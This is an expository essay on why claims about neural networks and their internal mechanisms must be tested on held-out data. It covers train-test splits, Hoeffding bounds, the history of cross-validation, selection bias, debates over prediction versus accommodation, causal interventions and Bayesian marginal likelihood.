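# Held-out data as the test of claimed mechanisms in neural networks

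## Training data, held-out data and claims about mechanism

In machine learning, held-out data are examples not used to form the model or the claim being tested. Researchers keep them back because a neural network can score perfectly on its training examples and still fail on new ones. A claim about how networks learn, or what a trained network computes internally, can fail in the same way, because researchers develop it by studying particular networks and inputs, and it may hold for few others. Researchers disagree about how far such claims need testing on new data.

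### Training and the three-way split

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that reads handwritten digits takes in an image as a list of pixel values and outputs one of the ten digits. The weights start at random values, so the first answers are worthless. During training, the computer takes an image with a known label and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output was. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for thousands of images, usually many times over. The network's rule for telling a 4 from a 9 comes from these examples, not from a programmer, and it is not visible from outside.

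*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 images of such digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The 60,000 are the training set, which the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. The share of them that the finished network labels correctly is its training accuracy. The 10,000 are the test set, which is used only for the final score and not for training or any choice made along the way. The share of these images that the network labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

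Researchers also need a validation set, because they usually train several networks, of different sizes or for different lengths of time, and keep one. Training accuracy is a poor guide to which one to keep, and choosing by test accuracy would let the test set shape the result. So they hold out a further portion of the data, say 10,000 of the 60,000 training digits, and choose by the score on that. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, stresses that a dataset's role depends on how it is used, whatever it is called. Someone who tries two learning methods on the "test set" and keeps the better one has used it as a validation set, and the winner's score on it is likely to be too high. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* says that the accuracies in the book's own experiments are validation accuracies for this reason. Public test sets have the same problem on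 a larger scale, because many teams use them repeatedly.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training set and its performance on held-out data. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe a network with about 1.6 million weights, trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. It labelled every training photograph correctly and 89.05% of the test photographs, a gap of about 11 points. When the experimenters switched off two standard precautions against fitting the training data too closely, test accuracy fell to 85.75% but training accuracy stayed at 100%, so the decline was visible only on the held-out data.

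### The lookup table

A program can be perfectly accurate on its training data and still do no better than chance on new data. As an extreme example, a program could store all 60,000 training digits with their labels. Given an image, it would return the label of an exact match, or "0" if there was none. It would score 100% on the training digits. It would almost never find a match for a new digit, because even the same person writing the same digit twice produces different pixels. It would therefore answer "0" almost every time and be right about one time in ten.

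A lookup table of the training images and a program that has learned to read digits can both score 100% on those images, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. On held-out images, the lookup table scores about 10%, while LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network on the list that LeCun and colleagues keep, scores 99%. The lookup table only memorises, meaning that it fits training examples one by one in a way that does not help with new ones. In a 2024 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Isola called such a program a "filing cabinet" and drew its output beside that of a small neural network fitted to the same few points. Both graphs pass through every point, but the filing cabinet's is a spike at each stored example and zero everywhere else, while the network's is a continuous curve that also gives plausible values between the points.

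Training accuracy can rank a model that has memorised its training data above one that has learned the general pattern. Dive into Deep Learning compares a student who has memorised the answers to past exams with one who has learned the patterns and gets about 90% on any exam. If the exam reuses old questions, the first student scores higher, with 100%.

A test score can mislead even when only some of the test cases were in the training data. In an example of Seldin's, a program has to predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the program memorises the answers for a random sample of n. Its error over all the students can be as low as one quarter, since it has memorised up to half the answers and guesses the rest. On students outside the sample, its error is one half, the same as guessing. A score that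 mixes seen and unseen cases therefore makes the program look as if it had learned something about birthdays. This kind of fault, in which information from the held-out data reaches the model or the researcher before the test, is called leakage.

A program that stores its training examples can still do well on new ones. Changing one line of the lookup table, so that it returns the label of the most similar stored image instead of requiring an exact match, makes it a nearest-neighbour program. It still scores 100% on its training digits, barring identical images with different labels. LeCun and colleagues list test errors of 5.0% and 3.09% for programs of this family on unprocessed images (some versions take a vote among several neighbours), compared with 4.7% for a simple neural network with 300 hidden units. So perfect training accuracy is no evidence against a program either, and the only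 way to find out how it handles inputs it has not stored is to test it on some. Nearly equal held-out scores also don't show that two programs work the same way, since searching stored images is quite different from what a trained network does.

### Why a held-out score is an honest estimate

A test set is still only a sample. A researcher wants to know the true error, the share of mistakes the network would make over an endless supply of new images from the same source, but can only measure the error on n images. If the network was complete before anyone drew those images, each image is like one toss of a biased coin that lands on "mistake" with probability equal to the true error. Averaged over all the samples one might have drawn, the measured error equals the true error, so it does not tend to make the network look better than it is.

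A single sample can of course be unlucky. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how unlucky:

P(|measured error − true error| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

The left side is the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than e. For 95% confidence, the right side is set to 0.05, which gives e = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For n = 1,000, this is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If a network makes 80 mistakes on 1,000 fresh digits, its measured error is 8% and its true error very probably lies between 3.7% and 12.3%.

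The margin depends on the formula's inputs and not on the network, so it is the same for ten weights, ten billion weights or a lookup table. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. With MNIST's 10,000 test images the margin is about 1.4 points, so the difference between 5.0% and 4.7% above could easily be chance. A margin of one point takes roughly 18,400 examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives 15,000 for the same margin because its bound covers error in one direction only, and about 10,000 by an approximation that is exact only for very large samples. A perfect score permits a tighter conclusion. Hardt and Recht show that a network with a true error above e classifies n examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−ne). If a network makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples, we can therefore say with 95%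 confidence that its true error is below about 0.3%.

All of this assumes that the test images are independent draws from the source the researcher cares about. That assumption fails under distribution shift, when the training and test data differ in kind. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. MNIST exists partly because of such a shift. The agency that collected the digits had meant to train on the handwriting of Census Bureau employees and test on that of high-school students, which is messier. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two sources in both sets. Which data count as held out also depends on the claim being tested. LeCun and colleagues made sure that no writer appears in both sets. If they had split the images at random, the test score would have measured how well a network reads new digits from writers it had trained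 on. That is a valid thing to measure, but most people would have taken the score to show how well the network reads digits from new writers.

On the training set, the argument fails at its first step. A proper test requires a function chosen before the examples, but in training the examples determine the function, as Schmidt (2023) explains in *Testing for Overfitting*. Changing a few examples would produce a different network, so the errors can't be treated as tosses of one coin with a bias fixed beforehand. For example, the lookup table has zero measured error on 60,000 training digits. Someone who applied Hoeffding's inequality anyway would get a margin of about 0.6 points and conclude with 95% confidence that the true error is below 0.6%, when it is about 90%.

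Seldin explains the bias with a team of archers. A coach asks each archer for one shot and sends the one with the best shot to the competition. If there are many poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Training selects in the same way among an enormous number of possible weight settings, with the training examples as the trial shots. Selection on a validation set is a milder case, and one can calculate its effect by multiplying the right side of Hoeffding's inequality by the number of candidates. With twenty networks and 1,000 validation images, the margin grows from 4.3 points to 5.8. Testing the selected network once on 1,000 fresh images brings the margin back to 4.3.

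### What to hold out for a claim about mechanism

So far we have discussed testing networks. Mechanism claims are statements about networks, and there are two kinds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that could explain how and why mechanisms form, from mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside trained networks for the parts and procedures that produce their behaviour. For example, "Networks that end training with smaller weights have smaller generalisation gaps" is a claim about how networks learn, while "This network answers 9 when it detects a closed loop at the top of the figure" is a claim about what one trained network computes. Claims of both kinds can be false. For interpretability, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes this part of its definition of a valid explanation, which must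 describe a causal chain among real components of the network and yield testable predictions.

For a claim about the network's own ability, such as "it reads digits", the researcher holds out examples: new images, preferably by new writers.

An explanation of a trained network needs to be tested on held-out inputs. Suppose a researcher studies a network's activity on 200 images of 4s and 9s and finds one internal unit that is strongly active whenever the network answers 9. Those 200 images are the discovery set, the inputs on which the researcher found the explanation. In a network with thousands of units, some unit will probably match the answers on 200 images by accident, which is the same selection problem as in the archery contest. The researcher should therefore write down the rule ("unit active, answer 9") and apply it to 4s and 9s they have not examined. They should score the rule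 against the network's own answers, including its mistakes, because the claim is about the network, not about handwriting. If the rule agrees with the network on 930 of 1,000 fresh inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same 4.3-point margin as before. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the unit affects the answer. To test that, the researcher has to intervene on fresh images, for instance by forcing the unit to zero and checking whether the network's answers change from 9 to 4.

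An input is held out for an explanation if the researcher did not use it to form that explanation, so it matters little whether fresh inputs come from the network's training set or its test set. An image that helped train the network can still serve as held-out data for the explanation, although a rule checked only on such images might not describe how the network handles unfamiliar ones. A test image is no longer held out once the researcher has used it to find the unit. Testing on new inputs of the same kind is only a minimum. *Position* (2026), an essay urging researchers to study how networks train, warns that explanations validated only on the distribution that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsolved how to ensure that an understanding of a network's internals carries over to inputs of a different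 kind.

Some interpretations include claims about things outside the network. For example, someone might find a mechanism in a network trained on biological data and infer that cells work the same way. Held-out inputs to the network cannot test that inference, however many there are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats such a finding as a source of hypotheses, which then need independent evidence from the relevant scientific field.

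To test a theory of learning, a researcher holds out whole training runs. Suppose a researcher trains fifty networks on MNIST, notices that those with smaller final weights have smaller generalisation gaps, and proposes this as a general law. The law is still untested, even though each network had its own proper test set, because the researcher derived it from those fifty gaps. Testing it requires more networks, ideally of another design or trained on other data, and a prediction recorded before anyone measures their gaps. Each run supplies only one observation about the law, however many images its test set holds. If the researcher uses the law to predict which network in a pair will have the smaller gap, and checks it on fifty independent pairs, the 95% margin is 19 points, so a success rate of 65% would still be compatible with chance. Reducing the margin to 4.3 points would take a thousand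 pairs, or two thousand networks.

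## The view that prediction on unseen data decides

Some researchers hold that new data are the only real test of a claim about mechanism. On this view, a researcher may arrive at a claim by any route, including luck or a search through thousands of candidates, and its agreement with the data that suggested it is very weak evidence for it. The lecture notes *Evaluating Statistical Models* explain why with the simple case of a straight line fitted to some points. Reporting the slope that best fits the training data only summarises those data. Barring an arithmetic error, the summary can't be wrong, but it "asserts nothing about the rest of the world". Using the line to predict other data makes a claim that could be false.

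### From shrinking correlations to cross-validation

Statisticians were setting data aside long before machine learning existed. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, cites an early example from a 1931 study of education by Larson. Larson used multiple regression, which predicts one quantity, such as a pupil's grade, from a weighted sum of others. The multiple correlation coefficient, R, measures how closely the predictions match the actual values. Larson split a sample at random, fitted the weights on one part, applied them to the other, and checked how much R fell.

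R shrinks because fitting adjusts the weights to the accidents of the sample as well as to any real relationship. Take 50 pupils and ten predictors that have nothing to do with grades. On the pupils who supplied the weights, R² will average 10/49, or about 0.20, although the weights are useless for anyone else. Stone thought Larson's inferences from the shrinkage "statistically reckless", and they prompted Wherry, in the same year, to propose a correction that needs no second sample. In its usual modern form, for n cases and k predictors, it is

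adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

This turns 10/49 into exactly zero, as it should. But the formula accounts only for the ten predictors in the final equation. If the researcher had picked those ten from a hundred because they fitted best, the correction would be too small. A fresh sample would still show the whole drop.

In a 1941 study of success in marriage, Horst found that the drop in predictability from an "original" sample to a "check" sample depended strongly on how the predictor was built. In 1951, Mosier, Cureton, Katzell and Wherry contributed papers to a symposium on "the need and means of cross-validation".

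Setting data aside has a cost, since the model then has less to learn from. In 1968 Mosteller and Tukey described a thriftier method, which in their phrase "squeezes the data almost dry". The statistician leaves out one case, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing case, and repeats this for every case in turn. The score is the average loss

C = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, ŷ₋ᵢ)

where yᵢ is the true value for case i, ŷ₋ᵢ is the prediction from a model fitted without case i, and L is the loss for that prediction. Stone's contribution was to use this score to choose between predictors, and to work out how to assess the result of such a choice. The winner's own score is too flattering, for the reason that applies to any validation set. So the statistician has to leave out case i, make the entire choice again on the remaining cases by leaving out a second case at a time, and only then predict case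 i. With 50 cases this takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 fits for each candidate.

In the notes *Cross-Validation*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the random split "one of the most brilliantly simple and compelling ideas in all of statistics". Stone was more guarded, and preferred the word "assessment" to "validation" because "validation" "has a ring of excessive confidence". Stone also said that a "prescription", meaning a family of candidate predictors, is neither true nor false and can only succeed or fail. That attitude suits someone who wants good predictions, but a claim about a mechanism is true or false, so anyone who applies Stone's method to one must also argue that success in prediction is a sign of truth.

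### Machines that read

*Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine* (Bledsoe and Browning, 1959) described a program that read letters and digits from a grid of 150 photocells. It grouped the cells at random into 75 pairs. Each cell registered dark or light, so a pair had four possible states. When the program learned an A, it recorded the state of every pair under "A". To read an unknown character, it compared each pair's state with the states recorded for each of the 36 letters and digits, and chose the letter or digit with the most matching pairs.

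An image that the program had already learned as an A would always score the full 75 for A, so the interesting case was a character it had not learned, which Bledsoe and Browning called "unlearned". They also considered treating all 150 cells as one group, but that would need 36 × 2¹⁵⁰ memory entries and the program could read only images identical to those it had learned, as a lookup table does. When the program treated each cell separately, the average share of hand-printed characters it read correctly fell from 56% after learning one alphabet to 46% after learning five. With pairs of cells, the share rose from 54% to 68%.

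At Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky tried the method on their own characters and could not reproduce the results. According to Hardt and Recht, Bledsoe then asked for their data, a set of punched cards with 36 characters from each of 50 writers. Bledsoe trained on 40 writers and tested on the other ten, which may have been the first train-test split in machine learning. The error rate was about 60%, although the 1959 paper had reported reading as many as 85% of hand-printed characters without repositioning them or using context. Both the unfamiliar handwriting and the coarse scans contributed to the errors. In later informal experiments, people misread 15.7% of the characters. Bledsoe attributed the errors to too little data. Other groups could still compare their methods on the same cards. Chow, using the same split, reduced the error rate to 41.7%, and Munson, Duda and Hart later reached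 31.7%.

Highleyman (1962), in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, treated designing a recogniser and testing it as separate stages that need different samples. He attached confidence intervals to published results and concluded that, when a fixed number of characters is divided between the two stages, the share for testing should never be smaller than the share for design and should sometimes be a good deal larger. By that rule Bledsoe should have tested on at least 25 writers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7.2 points for the 360 characters from ten writers, and 4.5 points for the 900 characters from 25. Both margins are too narrow, because characters by the same writer resemble each other and so are not independent. MNIST, with six training images for every test image, breaks Highleyman's rule, but 10,000 test images are plenty for most purposes.

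According to Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, however, researchers who worked on pattern recognition before the 1980s seldom justified a learning program by the share of labels it got right. They knew that training data, test data and methods varied too much between groups for the scores to be comparable. They valued "generality", the capacity to respond usefully to things the programmer had not foreseen. In 1952, Oettinger wrote a program at Cambridge that learned responses from a trainer's approval and disapproval. He thought it better than a more specialised one because it could learn tasks nobody had specified. This objection to scores is compatible with caring about unseen cases. If anything, these researchers wanted a wider range of unseen cases than a single sample of characters could supply.

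Sharing data addressed part of the complaint. Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, counts more than 50 requests for Highleyman's characters by August 1967, though Hardt and Recht think fewer than twenty copies may have existed. When Nagy asked universities, manufacturers and government laboratories in 1967 about common reference sets, the consensus was that they were "long overdue".

*Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) traces the later history of testing on held-out data. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook described the earlier habit of designing and testing a classifier with the same data as a mistake, known as "testing on the training data". In 1986 Charles Wayne, who ran a speech-recognition programme for the US defence research agency DARPA, began grading funded projects by their scores on shared datasets. Funding for artificial intelligence was scarce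 at the time because the field had promised more than it delivered. Kenneth Church, a speech and language researcher, later explained that Wayne's scheme won money because it was "glamour-and-deceitproof". From 1987, a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, spread the train-test split to the rest of machine learning.

### The best of a thousand useless features

The main argument for this view concerns selection, and one can check it with coin tosses. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to label each of 50 examples 0 or 1, and does the same to set the values of 1,000 yes/no features for each example, so no feature has any connection with the labels. The researcher then counts how many labels each feature matches, reading "yes" as 1, and keeps the one with the most matches.

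A single feature matches 25 labels on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5. The probability that it matches at least k of them is

P(X ≥ k) = [C(50, k) + C(50, k + 1) + … + C(50, 50)] / 2⁵⁰

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from 50. For k = 35 this comes to 0.0033, so 35 matches would be remarkable in a feature the researcher had picked beforehand. Among 1,000 features, though, about three will do that well. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0033)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 96%. Working out this last probability for every k from 1 to 50 and adding up the results gives the average number of matches for the best feature. It is 36.3 out of 50, or about 73%.

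On new examples the same feature is right 50% of the time, because the new coin tosses are independent of the old ones. On 1,000 new examples, its score will almost certainly fall between 45.7% and 54.3%.

The illusory accuracy falls slowly with more examples and rises with more candidate features. With 200 examples, the best of 1,000 features averages about 61%. With 50 examples and a million features, the best averages 83%. Combining features inflates accuracy further. A majority vote among the best 21 of the original 1,000 gets about 95% of the 50 labels right, but only 50% of new ones. A neural network in training can combine features in far more elaborate ways.

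The researcher also has to split the data before picking a feature. If the researcher picks the best feature on all 50 examples and then tests it on a random half of them, it will still average 73%, because those examples were used to choose it. If the researcher instead picks the best feature on 25 examples and tests it on the other 25, it will average 81% on the first set and 50% on the second.

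A statistical correction can also account for the number of features tried, if that number is known. A feature with 36 matches has a p-value of 0.0013, meaning that a useless feature would do at least that well 13 times in 10,000. Multiplying by the 1,000 features tried gives 1.3, so the result is no evidence that the feature is useful. But a researcher who has spent a month looking through a network's internal units, dropping some ideas and adjusting others, rarely knows how many candidate explanations there were. The held-out test doesn't require that number, which is probably its biggest practical advantage.

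This problem has appeared in published neuroscience. A brain scan records activity at tens of thousands of points. A researcher might select the points that respond more to faces than to houses, and then use the same scans to report how much more strongly they respond to faces. Noise helped some of those points qualify, so the reported difference is too large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this "double dipping". They examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, and found at least one such analysis in 42% of them. Another 14% gave too little detail to tell. The survey did not show that those papers' conclusions were false, since an effect can be real even when its reported size is exaggerated. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommended selecting with one set of data and measuring with another.

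Researchers who search a neural network for meaningful units run the same risk. They have less excuse for it, because running a network on a few thousand more inputs usually costs far less than scanning more people.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued over a more general version of the question. A theory accommodates an observation if its author built it to fit that observation, and predicts an observation if its author did not use that observation to build it. Predictivism is the view that successful predictions support a theory more than accommodated observations do.

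Karl Popper is the best-known defender of this view. In a lecture recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he asked what separates science from theories such as Marx's account of history and Freudian psychoanalysis, which their followers could fit to any event after it had happened. He contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted how far the sun should bend starlight and would have been in serious doubt if astronomers had measured something else.

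Held-out data are often older than the model they test. The MNIST digits existed for decades before researchers trained many of the networks now tested on them. Early writers on predictivism would not have called this prediction, because they distinguished prediction by timing and required the theory to come before the observation (Dellsén 2025, *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*). Zahar, Worrall and Gardner instead asked whether the theorist had used the observation to construct the theory. By their standard, an old test set can still test a model's predictions if nobody used it to develop the model.

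Most people's reaction to cheating suggests that the distinction between predicting data and accommodating them matters. *State of the field*, an essay on why novel prediction matters, describes a scientist who fits a theory to data already in hand and then presents the fit as a prediction. Gardner compared this to fabricating results. If accommodation were as good as prediction, it is hard to see what the scientist would gain by lying.

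One reply to this view goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Someone who proposes a theory without trying to fit the new observations must have had some other reason to propose it, and that reason makes the theory more credible. A theory made only to fit the data lacks this independent support. On this account, successful prediction only accompanies what makes the theory credible, and many Bayesians likewise deny that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. The reply fits the coin-toss example well, since nobody had any reason to favour the winning feature before seeing the labels. But when a researcher's earlier reasons are vague or undocumented, as they often are for a hunch about a network's internal workings, others can't weigh them, though they can still test the claim on unseen data.

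*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives a more precise account of what prediction adds, which is evidence against overfitting. A theory overfits when it fits the accidents of a sample along with its real pattern. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the points slightly. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten adjustable numbers and can pass through every point by swinging up and down between them, but it will usually be much further than the line from an eleventh measurement. Predicting the eleventh correctly is therefore some evidence that a theory's author did not overfit the first ten.

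Hitchcock and Sober suggest that prediction has an advantage over accommodation (fitting a theory to data already in hand) only when the method of fitting fails to guard against overfitting. If we know that a scientist took proper precautions, a correct prediction gives no further assurance that the theory isn't overfitted. That scientist might even do better by fitting all the data instead of holding some out, since a careful method improves with more data.

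A strict supporter of held-out testing can accept all this and ask how anyone would know that the precautions were sufficient. One well-known precaution, Akaike's information criterion, takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data and subtracts one for each adjustable number. This works reasonably well for a line and a polynomial. But applied naively to the network of about 1.6 million weights that Hardt and Recht describe, it ranks the network below blind guessing, even though the network labels 89% of new photographs correctly. A perfect fit to the 50,000 training photographs has a log-probability of at most zero, so the network scores at most −1,600,000. A program with no weights that guesses evenly among the ten categories scores −50,000 × ln 10, or about −115,000. Hitchcock and Sober's exemption could still apply in principle, but counting weights can't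 establish that it does for networks of this kind.

### Predictive accuracy as the judge of models

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that prediction should be the standard for statistics in general. He pictured nature as a box that takes in variables, such as a patient's test results, and puts out a response, such as whether the patient survives. One of the two cultures assumes a particular kind of mechanism inside the box, such as a weighted sum plus random noise. Its members fit the weights, check how well the model fits the data, and read the weights as facts about nature. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians worked this way. The other culture treats the inside of the box as unknown, looks for any procedure that predicts the response, and judges it by its accuracy on cases it was not fitted to.

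Breiman was interested in mechanisms too. He argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model, and apply to nature only to the extent that the model behaves as nature does. The obvious way to check this is to give both the same new case and compare the outputs. Testing fit on the original data is a weak substitute because badly wrong models often pass, especially when there are many variables.

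One of Breiman's examples used 19 measurements on each of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression, the standard method of the first culture, mispredicted survival for 17.4% of patients left out of the fitting. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reduced the error to 12.3%. The two methods also disagreed about which measurements mattered most. Breiman trusted the forest's answer because it came from the better predictor, even though nobody could read a mechanism directly from its hundreds of trees.

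For a mechanism claim, the black box is the trained network or the training procedure. Researchers can run new cases through either almost at will, which Breiman could not do with hepatitis patients.

Breiman pointed out that prediction does not always single out one mechanism. A statistician looking for the best equation that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets of five to choose from. Many of the resulting equations will typically have errors within 1% of the lowest, on the test set as well as on the training data, and each gives a different account of which variables matter.

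## The views that held-out accuracy is too little, or not needed

Breiman's equations predict almost equally well, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a mechanism from predictions alone. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers conclude that a mechanism claim must pass a held-out test and then a causal test. Others, mostly statisticians and computer scientists, think a held-out test is sometimes unnecessary because the training data or the network's weights can justify a conclusion about unseen cases.

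### Mechanisms as causes

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver described a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to an end condition. In a network that reads digits, the entities would be internal units, the activities would be their effects on one another, and the change would run from an image to an answer. A record of correct answers covers only the images and the answers, not the units or their effects on one another.

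Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to test the steps between input and output. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X that can affect Y only through X would change Y. Someone who can explain Y can therefore say what would have happened if things had been different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. It treats the network and the proposed explanation as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for how some variables determine the values of others. The explanation is correct if, once one model's variables are translated into the other's, matching interventions have matching effects.

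One of their examples is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. Each of its three gates outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The first gate compares A₁ with A₂ to set B₁, the second compares A₃ with A₄ to set B₂, and the third compares B₁ with B₂ to give the answer. A second circuit computes the same function using variables D₁ and D₂. D₁ is set in the same way as B₁, but D₂ is computed from all four inputs at once. The answer is a copy of D₂, and D₁ affects nothing.

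The two circuits give the same output on all 16 possible inputs, so even a test set containing every input could not distinguish them, but an intervention can. When all four inputs are 0, every internal variable is 1 and both circuits output 1. If we then force B₁ to 0, the first circuit's output changes to 0, whereas forcing D₁ to 0 leaves the second circuit's output at 1.

Real test sets also leave out most possible inputs. Suppose only the 9s in a collection of digits have thick strokes. A network that detects thick strokes and one that detects a closed loop could get the same score on any held-out sample from that collection. Researchers could tell the two networks apart by changing the conditions, for example by testing thin 9s.

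On the causal view, held-out accuracy is necessary, because a rule that fails on new inputs does not describe what the network does. It is insufficient because rival mechanisms can pass the same test. Joshi and colleagues make this argument in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which ranks questions by the evidence they need. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. On the lowest rung, a researcher asks whether some internal activity occurs together with refusal. On the middle rung, the researcher asks whether changing that activity changes how often the model refuses. On the top rung, the researcher asks whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it in fact obeyed. Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer a question on the next. For example,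 if activity in one layer predicts refusal, an earlier layer may cause both the activity and the refusal.

Adding held-out data does not show that a correlation is causal. A rule that predicts refusal on 100,000 new prompts is very good evidence of a correlation, but what the rule describes may or may not cause the refusals. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Finding out which one requires a magnet, because looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, however often it is repeated.

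Interventions also have limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* separates causal relevance from causal role with an example from songbirds. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also upsets circuits further along, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution. Similarly, when researchers disable an attention head in a neural network, a component that moves information between positions in a text, later components sometimes compensate by doing part of its work. Researchers should therefore state which operation a component performs, and derive from that which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

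We can redescribe the second of Geiger and colleagues' circuits as the first if we define B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, and allow interventions that change D₁ and D₂ together. Whether interventions can distinguish two mechanisms therefore depends on the choice of variables, and someone who claims to have found the mechanism has to defend that choice too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more than the usual faithfulness, which compares only outputs. Their standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. Researchers can measure both kinds of faithfulness on held-out inputs.

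Supporters of the prediction view can reply that a claim about what an intervention will do is also a prediction. "If I force this unit to zero, the answer will change from 9 to 4" predicts the result of an experiment nobody has run, and a researcher can hold out interventions as easily as images. I think this reply narrows the dispute a good deal, to the question of which predictions count. The causal view's objection is to accuracy on ordinary inputs. But the causal view still needs held-out inputs, because an intervention that produces refusal on the prompts in the discovery set may fail on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal.

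### The marginal likelihood as a running score

The opposing view, that evidence from training data can be enough, has a Bayesian form. A Bayesian model consists of a rule that gives the data a probability for each setting of the weights w, and a prior, a probability distribution over those settings chosen before seeing the data. Its marginal likelihood is the probability it gives the whole dataset D, averaged over the prior:

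p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

This looks like a measure of fit to the training data, but it is also a record of predictions. For two examples, the definition of conditional probability gives p(d₁, d₂) = p(d₁) p(d₂ | d₁). Applying the same step to each further example gives p(D) = p(d₁) p(d₂ | d₁) p(d₃ | d₁, d₂) and so on, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(D) = Σ log p(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

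Each term is the log-probability that the model gives to example i after learning from only the earlier examples. Every example therefore serves as held-out data once, before the model learns from it.

Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails. One model assumes that the coin is fair. The other assumes an unknown probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before the first toss. After h heads in m tosses, the second model gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(m + 2) on the next toss.

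| Toss | Fair coin | Unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Product | 1/8 | 1/12 |

Integration gives the same result. If q is the probability of heads, ∫ q²(1 − q) dq from 0 to 1 is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The order of the tosses doesn't affect the total. So the data favour the fair coin by three to two, 1/8 against 1/12. If the third toss had been heads, they would have favoured the unknown-bias model, 1/4 against 1/8.

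If q is instead fitted to all three tosses, its best value is 2/3, which gives them a probability of 4/27, or 0.148, compared with the fair coin's 0.125. A model with an adjustable bias can never do worse than the fair coin when fitted this way, because q can be set to one half. The marginal likelihood avoids this because it scores the third toss using only the first two.

The minimum-description-length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, leads to much the same score. If a model gives an event probability p, an efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits to record it. The three tosses take 3 bits with the fair-coin model and 3.58 bits with the other. The best model by this principle is the one that gives the shortest total record of the data, including any information needed about the model's settings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with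 compression, though they note that a compressed computer file doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents.

The marginal likelihood matters for mechanism claims because it penalises a hypothesis that could have fitted almost anything. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Mercury's irregular orbit. Early twentieth-century astronomers considered an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law of gravity. Each could have explained many different orbits, so each gave the observed orbit a low probability. General relativity allowed hardly any other orbit, and Jefferys and Berger calculated in 1991 that it had a much higher marginal likelihood. Astronomers had known of the irregularity for half a century before Einstein published the theory. A strict predictivist would discount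 this evidence if Einstein had used it to build the theory, but the Bayesian calculation gives it full weight.

The calculation is only as reliable as the prior. If a researcher tries a thousand priors and reports the one with the highest marginal likelihood, the selection problem returns. Lotfi and colleagues object that, even with a reasonable prior, the marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicted throughout its training, including when it had seen almost no data, whereas someone choosing a model wants to know how well it will predict after training.

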